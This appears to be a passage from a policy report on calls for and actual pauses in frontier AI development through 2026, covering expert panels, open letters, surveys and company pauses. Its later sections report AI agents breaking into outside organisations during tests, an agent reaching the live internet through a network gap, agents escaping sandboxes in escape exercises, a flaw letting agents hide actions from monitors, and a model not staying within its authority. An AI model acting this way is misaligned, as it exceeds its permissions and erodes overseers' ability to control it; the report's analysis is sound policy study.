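The AI panel's mandate only partly explains why it left out a halt. The UN's climate panel is also barred from prescribing policy, but in 2018, at governments' request, it published a long report on what limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require. The AI panel could assess a halt in the same way by examining how much time it would provide, who would have to take part and what benefits people would lose. It can choose subjects for its briefs without being asked. In July it listed planned subjects including child safety, the environment and how well existing governance works, the last of which might come close to covering a halt.

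The need for agreement among its 40 members also constrains the panel. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A recommendation to stop would be much harder to agree on than a finding about test results, and the panel could lose the confidence of governments that want AI quickly. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel can give governments shared evidence only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. The panel will have another chance to consider a halt in its fuller report, expected in 2027 according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

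Bengio's record shows how much the setting affects what scientists ask for. He signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause and the 2025 statement that asked for a prohibition, but the two bodies he leads have asked for neither. Someone who read only the official reports could easily conclude that leading scientists did not think a halt was worth asking for.

### A commission that wanted to go faster

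Some official bodies have told governments what to do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has 12 members, chosen by party leaders in Congress. It reports on the "national security implications" of trade and economic relations with China, and Congress expects it to make recommendations. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

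The commission's reasoning was about relative power. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He also said that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence for this. China was investing heavily in AI, and some Chinese companies said they wanted to build AGI, but this does not show that the Chinese government had a crash programme of the kind the commission wanted for the United States.

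The commission's mandate shaped its advice as much as the UN panel's mandate shaped its own. A body that exists to study the threat from China will compare American AI with Chinese AI, and it has little reason to ask whether the technology might endanger both countries. Truman's advisers made a similar comparison with the Soviet Union in January 1950, but they were right that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb.

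Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticised the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt had run Google and Wang then headed a company that supplied AI developers with data, so neither was an obvious opponent of American technology. They thought China would notice such a project and try to avoid being overtaken. It might sabotage the data centres or start a race.

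### Three letters

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It asked the laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts could check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

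No major developer announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, though not as a concession to the letter. Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, had registered a new AI company in March, the same month as the letter. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park and commissioned the report that would make no recommendations, rather than agreeing to a moratorium.

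Some people rejected the letter because they thought others would not pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, shared many of the signatories' fears, but told an interviewer in May 2023 that he hadn't signed because people in China would not stop if Americans did. He also thought a pause would be very hard to verify. Andrew Ng, who had been a member of the AAAI panel, called the pause a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and he thought it would be bad policy for governments to pause technologies they did not understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

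That autumn, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said many company leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race. His account is second-hand, and executives have reason to sound responsible when they talk to a campaigner. If they meant it, they faced the kind of dilemma game theorists describe.

The institute's October 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that could far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would not apply to existing models, and would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, retired military leaders and well-known figures from the American left and right. Because the statement names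 conditions for lifting the ban, the proposal is for a pause, though one that might never end.

The statement was easier to agree with than the 2023 letter, partly because nobody had yet built a superintelligence. The scientists who warned against mirror life had the same advantage. But few products depend on making a mirror bacterium, whereas companies could approach superintelligence by improving the systems they already sell. The statement did not specify at what point they would have to stop or who would enforce the ban. The condition about scientific agreement also raises the problem that the gene splicers faced in 1975, because researchers might need to work with very capable systems to learn how to control them.

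In July 2026 another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for tools to pace AI development jointly, without calling for an immediate stop. This was a smaller but more practical demand than that of the 2023 letter, which had asked companies to stop within weeks and prove it to one another, when nobody had a tested way to do so. Joint pacing would need tools such as the inspections and chip monitoring proposed for an AI treaty. A company could support building them without giving up anything immediately, so signing is a weaker sign of willingness to stop. AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026, but each decided for itself.

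### What surveys have found

Researchers are more divided than the letters might suggest. In October 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About as many chose a faster pace as a slower one. Their answers are now three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

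American adults are much more likely to want caution. Four organisations have asked them about this in different ways: Rethink Priorities, a research group; the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation; the polling company Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American leadership in technology; and the Future of Life Institute.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
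|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | About 2,400 American adults | A pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Best speed of global progress for humanity | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
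| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% keep the rules, 9% put speed first |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible |

Wording explains some of the differences. YouGov polls in April 2023 found 58 to 61 per cent support for a pause, depending on how the question described it, which is several points above the Rethink Priorities figure. Gallup asked about keeping rules, a much milder proposal than halting research. Two of the organisations were also campaigning for restrictions, but Gallup's partner was not, and Gallup's poll had the most lopsided result.

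None of these questions measured whether people believed that others would go ahead. The question for researchers excluded that possibility by having them assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. That is a sensible way to find out what pace they would like for the world, but it doesn't show whether they would slow down their own work while a rival did not.

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by Time in July 2024, came closer. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the pollsters described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could choose it without accepting any loss to China. In Gallup's survey, a large majority also thought it important for the United States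 to have more advanced AI than other countries. So many of the same people must have wanted both safety rules and an American lead, and Gallup did not make them choose between them.

### Why people who want a pause may still proceed

Someone can sincerely support a pause and still refuse to go first. In Katja Grace's stag hunt, the best result for each side is that both stop. Suppose a company's head agrees, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival will stop too. The company loses nothing if both stop, 10 units if it stops alone, 1 if only the rival stops, and 6 if neither does. Its expected loss is 3 units if it stops (0.3 × 10) and 2.5 if it proceeds (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6). It will therefore proceed, although its head would truthfully tell a pollster that everyone should stop.

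People also risk nothing by answering a survey. A researcher who ticks "slower" keeps the same job and salary, and a voter doesn't have to give up a useful product or explain why a foreign company has a better one. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, by contrast, choices affected what players earned, and people often chose the unsafe option. Most of the people polled will never have to decide whether to slow down. The executives and officials who will are too few to show up in a national sample, and they have more to gain from going ahead.

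A more useful survey would ask people who work at frontier developers or advise governments whether they would prefer that everyone paused, whether they would want their own side to pause if its main rival did not, and how likely they think the rival would be to pause if their own side did. If most answered yes, no and "unlikely", better verification might change what they did, but it would not if most answered no to the first question.

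The existing polls are better evidence about politics than about competition. They suggest that an American government that joined an agreement to slow AI down would face little public opposition at first, provided that other countries were bound by it too. It is harder to predict how long that support would last, because the people polled had not yet experienced the drawbacks of a slowdown.

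## Pauses by AI developers and the response of governments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work while their rivals carried on. Until then, people arguing about the effects of one AI company pausing had to rely on models, polls and comparisons with weapons. The 2026 pauses are real cases, although most of the details come from the companies themselves. At the start of that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause.

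### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow similar rules.

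Anthropic changed its policy on pauses on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promise with a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports, and outside review. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

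Anthropic made the stronger form of the race argument, which is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would find it harder to do safety research on the most capable models.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, warned in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also pointed out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. On balance, though, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

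Another weakness of the new condition is that it makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because the promise had never required it to stop a major model.

Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. About six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced pauses.

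### What the companies stopped

The first pauses followed the cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Soon after, it found signs that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human guidance.

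In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July 2026. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

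OpenAI's second pause began with a search exercise on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in training was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then widened the pause. The wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

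Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

| Date and developer | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
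| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in; signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of safe behaviour |
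| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Probably its own models' break-ins | Higher-risk training environments; external cyber evaluations | Model releases | Several weeks | None known |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | An agent in training reached the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models, which the pause did not cover | 11 days | Proof that the gap was closed, plus more security testing |
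| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Internal safety tests | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The existing GPT-6 Astra | No known end date | None known |

The two-week figure understates the disruption. On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays". Still, the company restarted its largest planned run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, it began releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

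OpenAI said it would never resume training the model that had reached the internet in September. The halt applied only to that model, and the research that produced it continued.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days. OpenAI seems to have counted from 20 September, when it stopped the affected run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between six and 11 days.

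Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. These let them leave their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), reach the live internet, and communicate between systems that were supposed to be isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software. OpenAI made repairs and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

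OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and also decided that it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a pilot review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

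### Why incidents stopped work when panels had not

The companies themselves decided on these pauses, after something had gone wrong or a model had done badly in a test. No expert panel asked for them. The United Nations panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident in September, after OpenAI's first pause. Outsiders did help uncover problems. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack an Education Department website, though OpenAI did not confirm this.

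An incident is a more convenient reason to stop than a warning because it exposes a particular fault, and the company can start again once engineers have repaired it. Biologists at Asilomar ended their pause in a similar way in 1975, when better containment let them resume work without knowing how large the danger was. Managers can also order a stop the same day they learn of an incident, which no panel can do.

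Companies also have selfish reasons to act on incidents, since a developer whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and worried customers. AI Impacts would probably not count these pauses among its resisted technologies, because some of the harm would have fallen on the companies themselves.

Waiting for an accident before stopping research relies on the first accidents being small. AI accidents have been small so far, and engineers could close the gaps that AI agents had used. The same approach would be a bad way to manage mirror life, because a single escape might be impossible to reverse.

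### What rivals released meanwhile

Other companies kept releasing models. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped the run that had reached the internet, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, although few customers could use the model at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

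These dates show that competitors did not hold back finished models in sympathy with OpenAI's pauses. They do not show that anyone took advantage of the pauses, because frontier models take months to train and test, so the companies must have begun this work before the pauses. If a pause makes rivals speed up, the effect should appear later, in hiring or in training runs brought forward, but companies publish too little about either for outsiders to check. Anthropic's own pause did not clearly follow OpenAI's example, since Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with.

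The pauses were also probably too short to change anyone's plans. A rival that learned of the September pause on the 25th had less than a week to respond before training resumed, and did not know how long the pause would last.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly for AI. He compared the problem to Tolkien's hobbits trying to rouse a giant tree-creature that takes a day to say hello. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the steps and the replies.

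The first step was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did. The second was for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and the third was global cooperation, both of which require others to agree. Sam Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right" without committing his company to anything.

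The two companies each promised to let outsiders monitor them, but left slowing down to a joint agreement. This is consistent with Anthropic's February policy and the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

Embedded evaluators could make such an agreement easier to reach. Rivals have no good way to check a company's claim that it has stopped a training run, but an evaluator with access to the company's computers might be able to confirm it. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop if the other does, that assurance could be enough to stop both. The evaluators would have to be independent of the company and free to publish their findings. They would also need enough access to check repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done with OpenAI's patches. Companies might also need a government's permission to slow down together, because competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing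 to limit what they produce.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each company can judge its own risks and wait when it needs to, nobody has to negotiate a joint slowdown. That may be good enough for faults that mainly hurt the company and its customers, but it works badly for a danger that everyone shares, because the company that takes the danger least seriously will go ahead, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

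### Trump refuses to brake

The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot", according to the Los Angeles Times.

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer is in a position to pause when it has a big lead. Herbert York's case for waiting on the hydrogen bomb also relied on an American lead. Trump saw the American lead in AI as a reason not to pause, because he wanted to protect it. If the lead was as large as he said, a pause of a few weeks would have done little harm. The common worry about falling behind China is more persuasive when the race is close.

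On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

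None of those measures requires a company to stop training, or sets a level of danger at which it should. They could still lead to pauses indirectly, because incidents prompted most of the pauses in 2026 and an auditor would make incidents harder to overlook or hide.

### Talks with China

Trump had already discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House that month. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November.

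Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Restrictions like these are meant to slow the other country's AI development, while the country that imposes them does not slow its own.

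Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and explained that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

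It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The two governments still had to settle the details of the warning channel when the presidents met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

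Like the Geneva conference of 1958, the plan to compare testing methods commits nobody to stop anything. But the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to pause nuclear testing, whereas neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to suspend any AI training. Their agreement on military decisions concerns how armies use AI. A warning channel could still be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because the government under attack might think it was deliberate and retaliate.

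### How much do the pauses prove?

One reading is that a leading company can stop training when it wants to. OpenAI interrupted training on its most capable models twice in about two months, while strong competitors were releasing new ones and no rival had promised to pause too. The company did not collapse or obviously lose its place among the leaders. These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible.

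The pauses can also be read as evidence of how little a leading developer is willing to stop. OpenAI kept selling its products throughout. Its two training pauses totalled at most 25 days, about seven per cent of a year, though some projects waited longer. Both pauses were for repairs, and neither led the company to ask publicly whether it should keep building such models.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra supports this second view. The company decided that the model had reached Critical, the highest level of danger in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. It then released Astra with stronger safeguards and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities. OpenAI had a reason beyond sales, since it argued in August that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers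 do. That argument may well be right, but it can justify releasing almost any model whose dangerous skills are also useful for defence.

A pause is also a poor measure of how much a company will give up for safety. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. A two-week pause takes up about four per cent of a year, so for that work the permanent monitoring may be a larger sacrifice than the pause. The pauses were useful mainly because OpenAI spent the time finding and repairing weaknesses, some in software that other people use.

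The evidence therefore fits the second reading better, except on whether a leading company can stop at all. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that a company can pause its work for a few weeks to fix a known fault. Neither faced a danger that no one knew how to fix, which would have required stopping without knowing when work could resume and given rivals much longer to catch up.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that harder case. Engineers can close a gap in a network within days, but the UN panel found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. If OpenAI withholds the model until it has a real remedy, while competitors sell comparable models, that will be better evidence of restraint than either of its training pauses. If it releases a slightly altered version a few months later, withholding the model will look more like an ordinary product delay.
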